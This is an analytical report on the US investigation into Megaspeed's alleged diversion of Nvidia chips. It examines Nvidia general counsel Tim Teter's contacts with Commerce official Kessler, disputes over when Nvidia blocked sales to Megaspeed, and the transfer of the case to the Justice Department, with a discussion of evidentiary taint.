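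There is some reason for caution about the answers. Singapore's police, who investigated Alice Huang separately, found insufficient evidence of any offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). By contrast, Teter told a White House official in about August 2026 that she was "not as important" in the company as she made out, according to a person familiar with the call in reporting summarised by Stanciuc. Investigators would need contracts, bank records and messages to settle who ran Megaspeed.

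Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census records serial numbers and the firm can inspect every site, it would be the closest thing yet to the complete count in the example, though it would still depend on an accurate list of what Megaspeed had bought.

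### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia first vetted Megaspeed when it took the company on as a customer in 2023. Teter testified that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", and that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue caused concern. A company that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars without any revenue must be getting the money from somewhere, even if having no revenue is normal for a new company. Asking about the source of the money might have led Nvidia to whoever was behind the purchases.

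Lawmakers also asked why Nvidia cannot tell where its chips are after it sells them. Teter replied that "these aren't products that have an inherent tracking mechanism in them", and compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota cars, according to AsiaOne. The comparison is partly fair, because Nvidia does not own the chips after the sale and needs permission to enter a customer's building. But one of the GB300 modules that Megaspeed ordered cost $3 million, and such modules need a data centre to run in. A supplier could track a few thousand of these machines far more easily than Dell could track its laptops.

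Nvidia sent employees to Megaspeed for voluntary compliance reviews, which had no government authority behind them. Teter acknowledged that the team had not physically verified every GPU and could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). When lawmakers asked whether fifty missing Blackwell chips would have raised flags about possible diversion, Teter did not know. Fifty chips would be easy to overlook in an inventory of this size, although they would be worth roughly $2 million at the prices Megaspeed was paying.

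In October 2025 one of these visits failed. Teter said Megaspeed told the Nvidia team that the Malaysian government was inspecting the facility, so "our people couldn't, like, open crates and the like". *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) adds that the Malaysian authorities reportedly wanted the equipment left in place. This may have been a genuine obstacle, but it meant Nvidia could not confirm what was in the crates.

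This casts doubt on Nvidia's public assurances about Megaspeed in October and November 2025. Nvidia may have finished the count before the November statement, and the October statement may have concerned a different visit. Teter's testimony does not settle either point, but the team could not have found evidence of diversion inside crates it was unable to open.

### When Nvidia stopped selling

The no-sell list is Nvidia's own and, unlike the government's Entity List, does not bind anyone else. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

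The departments wrote that Nvidia listed Megaspeed in June 2025. A week before the joint statement, Stanciuc reported that a company spokesman had told the Wall Street Journal that the listing took place that month. Teter could not recall a June listing. He testified that he ordered one in October, after the failed visit, saying "Let's block them." He added, "I'm only sure that we did it in October."

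The two sources for the June date may not be independent, because the joint statement may only repeat what Nvidia's spokesman told a newspaper. Teter said that Nvidia had not told the government about a June listing. Asked whether either department had consulted Nvidia before publishing the date, he replied, "Not to my knowledge," and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". The departments may have had another source, such as Nvidia's own records, but they did not cite one.

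It's also possible that Nvidia informally stopped taking orders in June and added the formal block in October. This would fit its October 2025 statement that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. A dated entry from the list would show when Nvidia added the block.

The date affects how Nvidia's conduct looks. If Nvidia acted in June, it cut Megaspeed off within weeks of the government's request for records and before Teter contacted Commerce in August. If it acted in October, it listed Megaspeed about five months after the request, in the same month that the New York Times revealed the investigation.

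Nvidia's reason for blocking Megaspeed is also in dispute. Teter told Congress that he acted because Megaspeed had denied access. The person familiar with his 2026 call to the White House official said Teter had cited bad publicity around Alice Huang. Jensen Huang told the committees on 1 December that he did not recall knowing the reason and had learned of the block "quite a bit later", but Teter testified that he told Jensen Huang "right away". Jensen Huang also described Megaspeed as a small customer by then. That may be true of its direct orders from Nvidia, but Megaspeed's internal records list an $804 million order from Aivres in July 2025.

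### The chips that arrived afterwards

Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia hardware after both dates, including 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. YAC News based its total on trade records that run to February 2026.

The best-supported explanation for the November chips is that they came from Megaspeed's July order of 249 modules from Aivres. GB300 chips normally come in racks of 72. If each module was one such rack, the order was for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November imports were 17,544 chips, or 98% of that number, and their value of about $787 million works out to almost exactly the same price per chip. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although only the shipping documents could prove that the chips came from the July order.

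Teter's testimony helps explain how a delivery like this could go ahead. Nvidia does not automatically notify server makers when it puts a company on the no-sell list, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Aivres may therefore not have been told to cancel. But Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, so it could have noticed that Megaspeed was still buying. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows the chips will go to a cloud company that is diverting them. He said that even in December 2026 he knew of no diversion by Megaspeed, so by his account this duty never arose.

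Another possible explanation is that Nvidia's listing named only Megaspeed and may not have covered orders from its affiliate Speedmatrix, which did much of the buying. Commerce put six affiliates on the Entity List along with Megaspeed in November 2026, so it evidently thought that affiliates mattered (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia*). But Nvidia has not published the wording of its own listing, so it is unclear whether it ever excluded Speedmatrix. Resellers could also have supplied Megaspeed without Nvidia's knowledge, though there is no public evidence that they did.

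Nvidia's spokesman said that since the ban, Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. These shipments might account for some of the later entries in the trade records, but not for 17,544 new chips. The published total for the months after November 2025 does not separate replacement parts from the last few racks of the July order or from new purchases.

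## Nvidia's call and email to Commerce

In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Megaspeed, and in August he emailed the agents investigating the company. The public learned of this in November 2026, when Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported it in the New York Times on the 9th. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted their article. Bloomberg's report, which Yahoo Finance also carried, was out by the 11th. On 2 December Teter described the contact under oath to two House committees. His account matches the reports on the main events and adds what happened before the call.

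### What led to the call

The New York Times could not establish why Teter had approached the department, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Teter gave a reason in his testimony, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, had met Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed and discussed the Singaporean government's investigation of her. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed.

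Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, probably within days. Shortly afterwards he spoke to Kessler about what he called Nvidia's "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials. This is presumably the phone call Bloomberg reported. The committee's summary gives no dates for the meeting or the call, but both probably fell between June 2025, when Singaporean officers and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed, and Teter's email in August.

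Teter had already heard from Megaspeed when he called Kessler. A lawyer would want to hear from a client's customer that was in trouble, but this meant Nvidia was in touch with Megaspeed while asking the government about the investigation. Anything Commerce told Nvidia could therefore have reached Megaspeed. There is no public evidence that Teter passed anything on, and by his account the agents gave him nothing to pass on.

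Lawmakers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility." According to YAC News, Nvidia said instead that Teter got in touch to share what the company knew, learn what the rules required and help prevent illegal transshipment. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, believed after the interview that Teter was "truthfully not aware" of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

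Teter's job also included checking on a troubled customer. Mast said Jensen Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

It is less obvious why Teter went to Kessler. Commerce's investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May, so the company already had contacts on the case. Kessler is a political appointee who runs the whole bureau. But the bureau also decides export licences, which Nvidia needs, so Nvidia's general counsel had ordinary reasons to know him. The two men did work together later. In early 2026 Kessler sent Teter draft conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter collected edits from Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and joined a call with US agencies to explain which terms the buyers would accept,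 as Evans recounts from the transcript.

That work came after the Megaspeed call and did not concern the investigation, but it illustrates the difficulty with Kessler's position. Kessler negotiates with Nvidia over its sales and also supervises the agents who investigate one of its customers, so a call that would be routine on licensing can look improper on enforcement.

### The email of August 2025

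Teter emailed the agents to ask for information about the Megaspeed inquiry and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to reach out about the case. A Commerce official later told Reuters that Nvidia had requested a meeting with one of the investigators, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

According to Stanciuc's summary of the New York Times account, the agents declined the meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied that they should carry on strictly by the book, and that he had not directed them to share information with Nvidia.

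Teter, too, recalled a refusal. He testified that when he asked BIS enforcement officials about the Megaspeed investigation, they said it would be "highly unusual" for them to provide information about an "ongoing investigation". On the public evidence, Nvidia learned nothing about the case from the agents.

The accounts differ slightly on what Kessler had told Teter beforehand. According to the New York Times, Teter wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission. Kessler testified that he had directed Teter to the right officials. An official who refers an awkward call to enforcement is arguably keeping himself out of the case, while one who gives a company permission to question the agents is lending it some of his authority. Kessler could have understood their short conversation as a referral and Teter could have understood it as permission, but the agents had only Teter's email to go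 on.

Kessler's reported reply counts in his favour if the Commerce official described it accurately, because it left the agents free to refuse. But it does not show whether he had given permission. The evidence for the reply is also weaker than it seems. When asked about the contact, a BIS spokesman said that "BIS conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", which is nearly the wording that the unnamed official attributed to Kessler. The department may have been repeating a prepared answer, and only the email itself would confirm that Kessler used those words at the time.

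Nvidia has not denied the contact. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that the company consulted officials to answer their questions. A spokesperson told Reuters that the contact was normal conduct for an American company, which consults the department to answer questions, provide information and "request their guidance and instructions".

### What is normal when a supplier talks to investigators

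Agents and companies often talk. A supplier that receives a request for records usually answers through its lawyers, who may call to ask what period the request covers or whether they can send invoices instead of emails. A supplier can also report anything suspicious it finds, or ask BIS if it is unsure whether it may ship an order. The New York Times noted that it is "not necessarily unusual" for Commerce agents to speak with a company's representatives about issues involving the company.

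In most of these exchanges, the supplier gives information to the government. Agents can take a supplier's records, listen to its concerns and tell it what the rules require without revealing anything about the case. BIS can also stop sales without explaining why, by informing a company that supplying a particular customer now requires a licence. The 2018 Act protects evidence gathered in an investigation from public release unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

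Investigators also have practical reasons for keeping quiet. In a hypothetical case, agents tell a supplier they plan to open 200 crates in a Malaysian warehouse next week. The supplier's sales manager, trying to be helpful, asks the customer to have the paperwork ready. The customer now has a week to move the crates, and the agents may find them gone. A supplier's employees may have to testify later, and their testimony is more useful if they describe what they saw without having learned the investigators' theory. Early in an investigation, agents also cannot be sure that the supplier itself did nothing wrong.

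Unlike a routine exchange, Teter's email concerned an investigation of another company, with which Nvidia was in contact, and it used Kessler's name. According to the New York Times, the agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked Kessler, their superior, whom President Trump had nominated to the post.

An agent who receives such an email can't easily tell whether Kessler supports the request or only the company does. Refusing might annoy Kessler if he had approved it, but answering without his approval would disclose a case to an outsider on that outsider's word. The agents sensibly declined the meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, which avoided both mistakes and created a written record. Kessler's reply, as the Commerce official described it, supported them.

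Some current and former officials went further and told the New York Times that Kessler's own dealings with Nvidia violated government procedure and could taint the case. The charge is hard to assess because neither Slashdot's extract nor Stanciuc's summary identifies the procedure, and an under secretary may lawfully take calls from companies and has authority over BIS enforcement. Some of them said Kessler had "perhaps inadvertently" exposed himself to accusations of undue influence, meaning the use of his position, rather than the evidence, to affect what investigators did. Commerce says Kessler told the agents to follow the rules and never told them to share anything.

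Mast was harsher. After hearing all of Teter's evidence, he told Axios that Kessler was to blame, not Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Having heard that evidence gives his opinion some weight, but it is a politician's judgement, and no court or inspector has found that Kessler broke a rule.

### Whether Nvidia was a witness, a supplier or a subject

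How suspicious the contact looks depends partly on Nvidia's position in the case. Federal prosecutors usually distinguish between targets, subjects and witnesses. The Justice Department's manual for its lawyers defines a target as someone whom substantial evidence links to a crime and whom the prosecutor expects to charge, and a subject as someone whose conduct is within the scope of a grand jury's investigation. The manual does not define a witness, but lawyers usually use the word for someone who has useful information and is not under suspicion.

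"Cooperating supplier" describes any seller that hands over records and answers questions about a customer, whether it volunteers or has to. The term is not a legal status. Such a company is normally a witness, but it can become a subject if its records suggest it knew where the goods were going. An employee can also be a subject while the company remains a witness.

In August 2025 Nvidia was a supplier from which Commerce had requested records. No public source describes it as a subject at that time. Formal labels such as "subject" and "witness" are prosecutors' terms, so they fit poorly with a period when Commerce was still running the investigation. Sixteen months later, according to Stanciuc, the Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. A subpoena is compulsory, so it goes further than the May 2025 request, but prosecutors routinely send them to banks, shippers and suppliers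 they do not suspect of anything. Witness status does not give Nvidia immunity, and prosecutors can change it as the evidence changes.

Even as a witness, Nvidia had something at stake. A supplier's duties depend on what it knows, so the agents' findings about Megaspeed could affect what Nvidia was allowed to do next. This gave Nvidia a lawful reason to ask about the investigation. But the agents had reason to be careful about answering, because sharing their suspicions would change what Nvidia could later be said to have known.

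Lawyers for witnesses, subjects and targets all call investigators to ask where their clients stand. If Teter had asked only whether Nvidia was under investigation or could keep supplying Megaspeed, the call would not have seemed strange, whether or not the agents answered. Asking what was happening in the investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer, was harder to justify.

### The two instructions to the agents

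Bloomberg also reported that in 2025, weeks after Teter's call to Kessler, someone told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not identified who gave the order about Nvidia or on what authority, according to YAC News, and has not said whether either order affected the investigation.

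Kessler did not respond to reporters' questions about the instruction on contact. The BIS spokesman gave the "by the book" answer and added that enforcement was at an all-time high. That claim is about the bureau's overall enforcement and could be true whatever happened in this case.

The instruction on contact may have been innocent. After a company's lawyer has written to agents over their superior's name, a manager might want all further messages to go through one office, so that nobody answers by accident and the bureau keeps a complete file. Organisations often do this when lawyers are involved. A single channel would also have stopped Nvidia from trying one agent after another.

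The choice of Kessler as the channel is harder to defend. His conversation with Nvidia was what had worried the agents, so a manager who wanted to protect the case would more naturally have picked a career official or a department lawyer. The instruction also applied in both directions, so investigators with follow-up questions for Nvidia, which held the sales records, would have needed clearance from a political appointee who was also in charge of Nvidia's licences. Even if Kessler approved every request quickly, the agents would have had to tell him what they wanted to ask, and might have hesitated to ask questions that were awkward for the company.

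Bloomberg places the instruction weeks after a call that nobody has dated, so it could have come before or after the August email. If it came before, the agents who forwarded Teter's emails to Kessler may only have been obeying it, and the forwarding is little evidence of how alarmed they were. If it came after, it may have been Commerce's response to the emails, and perhaps an attempt to fix the problem the agents had raised. YAC News points out that the instruction coming after the call does not by itself establish that the call caused it.

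The order not to name Megaspeed also has an ordinary explanation. Investigators often keep a suspect's name out of letters and emails to avoid tipping it off or damaging a company that may be innocent. Bloomberg's account does not place this order as close in time to the call. How much the order hindered the agents would depend on its scope. They could still ask a freight company about a shipment number, or a server maker about all its deliveries to an address in Malaysia. But they could not ask for a company's sales to Megaspeed, as they had asked Nvidia in May, without naming Megaspeed. If "external" included other governments, the order would have made it awkward to work with the Singaporean officers who had joined the June inspection.

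This means the Commerce official's account, in which Kessler left the agents to pursue the case, is incomplete, though it doesn't establish that the agents lost a lead. The official may have described Kessler's email correctly, and the instructions may have come from someone else or at a different time. Commerce could resolve the matter by releasing both instructions with their dates and senders.

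### How well Nvidia's explanation fits

Nvidia says Teter meant to give information, learn what the rules required and help stop transshipment. The New York Times describes an email that sought information. Both accounts can be accurate, since a lawyer may offer help and ask questions in the same message. But Teter's testimony supports the newspaper's account more than Nvidia's. He said his colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on, and that he then asked the enforcement officials about the investigation. The committee's summary of that testimony does not mention him offering them anything, but the Republicans who drafted it chose what to include.

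The claim that Nvidia was looking for guidance is plausible on its face. Its customer Megaspeed was under investigation in two countries and had placed a large order with Aivres in July, so a general counsel might well have wanted to know in August whether to let such deliveries go ahead. How plausible the claim is depends on when Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed, which remains in dispute. The Commerce and Justice Departments wrote that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June, in which case it had less need to ask in August whether it could keep selling. Teter testified that he first ordered the block in October, which fits the claim better because the question would still have been open in August. According to the committee's summary, Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, but the summary gives no date.

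Nvidia has also said that it asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. It is unclear how this relates to Teter's contact with enforcement officials. By his account, they told him that they would not normally discuss an open case, which is not permission to keep selling. Either another official answered Nvidia's question at another time, or Nvidia took the lack of an objection as a no. A copy of the question and the reply would show whether Nvidia asked for guidance and followed it.

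After contacting Kessler, Teter approached another political official about Megaspeed. Stanciuc reported that he spoke to a White House official about the company and Alice Huang in about August 2026, when the Justice Department was already in charge of the case. This later call is not evidence of what Teter wanted in 2025, but it makes the earlier call look less like a one-off enquiry to the wrong person.

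### Which points have a named source

The two original reports do not contradict each other on any major event. The New York Times focuses on the email, the agents' alarm and the transfer of the case to the Justice Department, and Bloomberg adds the instructions. Teter's sworn testimony has since provided a named source for the beginning of the sequence, but most of what has been reported about events inside Commerce still comes from anonymous sources.

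| Event | Main source | Named source? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia executives meet Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Yes, Teter, who learned of the meeting by email |
| Teter speaks to Kessler | Bloomberg and Teter's testimony | Yes, Teter |
| The August email says that Kessler gave permission | The New York Times | No, though Teter testified that Kessler referred him to the officials |
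| Nvidia asks for a meeting | AsiaOne, from Reuters | No |
| The agents decline to help | The New York Times and Teter's testimony | Yes, Teter, for the refusal to share information |
| The agents forward the emails to Kessler | The New York Times | No |
| Kessler tells them to go by the book | The New York Times | No, an unnamed Commerce official |
| The agents must clear contact with Nvidia and must not name Megaspeed | Bloomberg, through YAC News | No |

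Some unnamed officials accused Kessler of breaking procedure, while the Commerce official, also unnamed, defended him. Neither side disputed that the email existed or that it used Kessler's name. Because the two sides have opposite interests, their agreement makes those facts a little more likely to be right. The reply and the instructions lack that support because only one side has described each of them.

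The Department of Justice text of the departments' joint statement of 17 November 2026 does not mention August, so it neither confirms nor denies any of this. The omission alone proves nothing, since departments seldom discuss contacts with witnesses in an open case.

Congress began asking for the documents almost at once. On 11 November, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators demanded that Commerce, the State Department and the White House preserve their records on Nvidia's chip exports. The senators described the contact only as "reported" and cited the New York Times, so their letter is not independent evidence that the contact took place. A day later, three House chairmen asked Teter, Kessler and Jensen Huang to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*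 (2026).

On 19 November, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick whether Commerce had allowed Nvidia "to interfere with enforcement activity". They gave the department until 1 December to answer and produce the relevant documents. EconoTimes reported that the Senate Banking Committee has scheduled Lutnick's testimony for 17 December.

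## What it meant to move the case to the Justice Department

In November 2026, headline writers called the same event a halt, a pause and a takeover. The choice of word affects whether readers think the government stopped investigating Megaspeed or only changed who was in charge.

### Referral, change of lead, pause and closure

An agency makes a referral when it takes its evidence to prosecutors and asks them to bring charges. The prosecutors may refuse, and the agency can still impose its own penalties. No public account describes Commerce formally referring Megaspeed. Instead, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) retells a New York Times report that Justice asked for the case.

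When the lead agency changes, the new one directs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and when to make arrests. Agents from the first agency can keep working under it. A change of lead agency is the best-supported description of what happened in the Megaspeed case, because both departments confirmed in a joint statement on the Department of Justice website that Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation".

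An agency that pauses a civil inquiry stops working towards a fine or other civil sanction while prosecutors pursue a criminal case. It keeps its file and can resume later. The evidence for a pause in this case is limited. Unnamed people told the New York Times that Justice had asked Commerce to pause, and neither department has confirmed or specifically denied it. It may have been more than an ordinary civil pause. According to the extract on Slashdot, the agents' "work came to a sudden halt", which would include any criminal work they were doing. BIS agents often stay on a case after prosecutors join it, so taking them off it entirely would be unusual.

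Nothing public suggests that either department closed the case, with or without a penalty. The departments described a continuing investigation on 17 November 2026, and prosecutors brought charges involving Megaspeed three weeks later. The word "halted" in Stanciuc's headline is accurate for Commerce's own work if the newspaper's sources are right, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the government had dropped the case.

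### How an export case reaches prosecutors

BIS has its own criminal investigators, who can carry out searches and make arrests. Agents often start without knowing whether a case will end in a fine or a trial, because the same shipment can be both a civil violation and a crime. The difference is usually what the exporter knew. If agents find messages in which an exporter discusses the licence requirement and then fakes the paperwork, they can take the case to a US attorney's office, the Justice Department's local branch. If the exporter made a careless mistake, BIS may send a warning letter or seek a civil penalty.

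The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a typical division of work between investigators and prosecutors. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The BIS field office in Dallas investigated alongside Homeland Security Investigations and two FBI offices. Prosecutors in Texas handled the case with lawyers from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section in Washington. BIS agents stayed involved after prosecutors took the case and were still investigating when the department announced it that December.

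### Why prosecutors ask an agency to wait

The government may investigate the same conduct civilly and criminally at once, which lawyers call parallel proceedings. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), but distinguished cases in which the government brings a civil action solely to get evidence for a prosecution. A prosecutor may prefer that the agency stop its civil investigation to avoid being accused of using it that way.

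There are also tactical reasons. A company that contests BIS civil charges can request documents and question witnesses under oath, so it may learn much of the government's evidence before any criminal trial. A witness who is interviewed again may also contradict an earlier statement, and a defence lawyer can use the contradiction.

A public civil case can also alert other suspects. In the Texas investigation, the owner pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and agents arrested the next two suspects on 28 November and 3 December. If BIS had announced a fine against the company on the day of the plea, the others would have had at least seven weeks to destroy records or leave the country.

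The Justice Department can ask BIS to pause its work on a case but cannot order it to. The 2018 Act lets BIS impose civil penalties whether or not prosecutors bring charges. BIS usually cooperates, because its agents want the prosecution to succeed. It would normally put off interviews, demands for records, civil charges and settlement talks that could interfere with the criminal case. It can still decide licence applications, inspect other buyers, warn suppliers and lend its agents to the prosecutors.

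BIS can also restrict future sales. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, while Justice was leading the criminal case. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) suggests that lawmakers ask what Commerce did in the nearly 18 months between the June 2025 check and that listing. A pause that began in late 2025 could explain only the later part of the delay, and only if Justice asked Commerce to hold back the listing as well as its investigation.

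BIS loses little legally by waiting. It generally has five years from a violation to start a civil penalty case, so it would have until June 2029 to start one over a June 2024 shipment. BIS can give its file to prosecutors, but they generally need a court order to share grand jury material with BIS for a civil case, so BIS might have to collect some evidence again.

The practical harm from a delay can be greater, because chips move and employees leave. Megaspeed imported GB300 chips in November 2025, around the time Commerce reportedly stopped work. If the BIS agents had already stopped, it was up to the Justice Department to find out where those chips went. No public source establishes whether anyone did.

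### The maximum penalties

Besides the 20-year prison maximum, the Export Control Reform Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. The Act sets the same maximum fine for companies, although general federal sentencing law allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime. Prosecutors can also add other charges, such as the smuggling charges in the Texas case, which carried up to ten years in prison.

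The Act caps civil penalties at $300,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by 2025. BIS can also revoke licences and bar a violator from taking part in exports of controlled US goods.

The fixed sum sets the civil limit for a $50,000 shipment, since twice the value is only $100,000. The value matters far more when the shipment contains AI servers. Speedmatrix received $25.4 million of servers in one June 2024 entry. If BIS proved that this shipment broke the rules, which it has not done, the maximum civil penalty would be $50.8 million, about fifty times the criminal fine in the Act. Megaspeed denies any violation.

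Moving the case to the Justice Department did not necessarily expose the company to a bigger fine. It mattered more to the people involved, because the Justice Department can seek prison sentences and BIS cannot. Prosecutors would still have to get a defendant into an American court, which usually requires extradition if the person stays outside the United States.

### What taint means

Taint is damage to a case caused by improper conduct or contact that a defendant could later use against the prosecution. It takes several forms, which courts treat differently.

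The best-known problem is illegally obtained evidence. If agents search a home without the warrant they need, a judge may exclude what they found and any further evidence it led them to. This rule protects the defendant's own constitutional rights, and an email from Nvidia to BIS agents does not violate Megaspeed's, even if it was improper.

A breach of internal procedure usually helps a defendant even less. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded conversations without the approval their agency's rules required, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings. Even if Kessler broke procedure in dealing with Nvidia, as some officials allege and Commerce disputes, a judge would probably not exclude the Megaspeed evidence for that reason alone.

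Disclosure is a more realistic problem for the prosecution. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to give the defence favourable evidence that could affect the outcome. The Supreme Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that they also have to find out what others working on the case for the government know. Defence lawyers can use such material to attack the quality of the investigation, as the Court recognised in the same case, and a jury that distrusts the investigators may doubt sound evidence.

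The most serious damage a leak can do is practical, because no court ruling can bring back evidence that a suspect has moved or destroyed. By all public accounts, though, the BIS agents refused to tell Nvidia about the case.

The timing of Teter's August 2025 email to the agents also limits the possible damage. Commerce had already requested Nvidia's sales records and inspected Megaspeed by then, so the email cannot have influenced how the agents gathered that evidence. A defence lawyer could still argue that it influenced what they did with the evidence.

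### A hypothetical trial

Suppose a fictional server company, Northbay, has bought 5,000 chips, and its director is on trial for sending some of them to China. BIS agents obtained the supplier's sales records in May and counted only 2,000 chips at Northbay's data centre in June. In August the supplier's lawyer emailed the agents to ask about the case, saying the head of their bureau had allowed the contact. The agents refused to discuss the case. In September the supplier's sales manager told them that Northbay's director had once asked about delivery to Shenzhen.

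The director's lawyer would first demand every message between the supplier, the agents and the head of the bureau. The lawyer could then ask an agent in front of the jury whether the email had made the team more careful around the supplier. If the agents had never examined what the supplier knew, the lawyer could suggest that they had protected a powerful company and blamed its customer. The lawyer could also suggest that the sales manager had told the story about Shenzhen to keep suspicion off the supplier.

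The lawyer might then ask the judge to dismiss the case. The request would probably fail, because judges rarely dismiss charges over official misconduct unless it harmed the defendant, and here the agents disclosed nothing. The May records and the June count would also withstand a challenge, since the agents had both before the email arrived, but the September interview would be more vulnerable.

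Now suppose the Justice Department took over in October and assigned FBI agents who did not report to the head of the bureau. They interviewed the sales manager again, obtained Northbay's bank records and found a message in which the director told someone to send 3,000 chips to Shenzhen. Prosecutors could build their case on the message and the bank records, and might not need the sales manager. The defence could still bring up the August email, but it would have little to do with the main evidence.

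The change of lead would help much less if the FBI agents copied the old file and relied on the September interview. The change also would not remove the duty to disclose the email. If a BIS agent had to testify about the June count, the defence could ask that agent about the email. If someone at BIS had warned the supplier in August, and the supplier had warned the director, the missing 3,000 chips might be out of reach before the FBI started.

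The protection also depends on how much the jury trusts the new department. In the real case, Weissmann (2026) argues in *BLANCHE BOMBS* that Attorney General Todd Blanche uses Justice as "the president's instrumentality" and leaves cases such as Nvidia's uninvestigated. Weissmann once led the department's fraud section, so he knows how it handles corporate cases. But he wrote on 2 December, and the charges filed six days later make it hard to say that Justice was doing nothing about the chips.

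Moving the case to the Justice Department took Kessler out of the chain of command for the criminal case, but it did not settle whether Kessler or anyone else at Commerce had acted improperly. The New York Times reported that Kessler's discussions with Nvidia could themselves be investigated. On 6 December Blanche said that Justice was not investigating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026).

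### Two accounts of the transfer

Almost all public information about the pause comes from one New York Times article, so the many outlets that repeated it do not add independent support. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) labels the pause an allegation from unnamed sources but cites the joint statement for the Justice Department's lead role.

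| Point | The New York Times, November 2026 | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| When Commerce's work stopped | Late 2025 | No mention |
| When Justice took the lead | 2025, after Teter's email | After the June 2025 check |
| Reason for the change | To protect the case from possible compromise | None given |
| Request to pause | Yes, from Justice | No mention |
| Nvidia's contact | Alarmed the agents | No mention |

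The New York Times described Commerce's inquiry as "active" on 9 October 2025. If that was right, the halt came between then and the end of the year, at least 39 days and possibly as much as five months after Teter's August email. According to the November article, officials "quickly" transferred the case to avoid any compromise. They may have moved quickly once they decided to act, but they do not seem to have acted as soon as the email arrived.

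The joint statement gives a different impression. It says "Following this enforcement action", referring to the June check, and a reader would probably conclude that Justice took over that summer because the check had gone well. Taken literally, the phrase allows any later date, including one in November or December, so the two accounts are compatible on the order of events.

The accounts conflict if Justice was already in charge before August. In that case, the email could not have prompted the transfer, although Teter's earlier call to Kessler, which has no public date, might have. The accounts may instead describe two steps, with Justice taking the formal lead in the summer and asking Commerce to stop its own work months later. That would reconcile the dates but would still conflict with the newspaper's claim that the transfer itself followed the email. Justice's written request to Commerce,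 if there was one, would probably show the order of events.

The newspaper's evidence for why Justice wanted the case is weaker than its evidence for the order of events. Its sources for the motive were "current and former government officials and others familiar with the incident", and the article did not identify them as the people at Justice who asked for the pause. They may have known Justice's reasons or may have been giving their own explanation. Justice could also have asked for the pause for ordinary reasons that apply in any criminal case.

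The joint statement mentions neither the contact nor the pause, and it also omits the late-2024 request for records that Teter described, according to EconoTimes. The departments had less reason to avoid mentioning the pause than the contact, because the pause concerned only how they divided the work. They published the statement to correct inaccurate reporting, and the pause was the main claim of the most prominent article, so they could easily have denied it. Because they did not, the pause is somewhat more likely to have happened.

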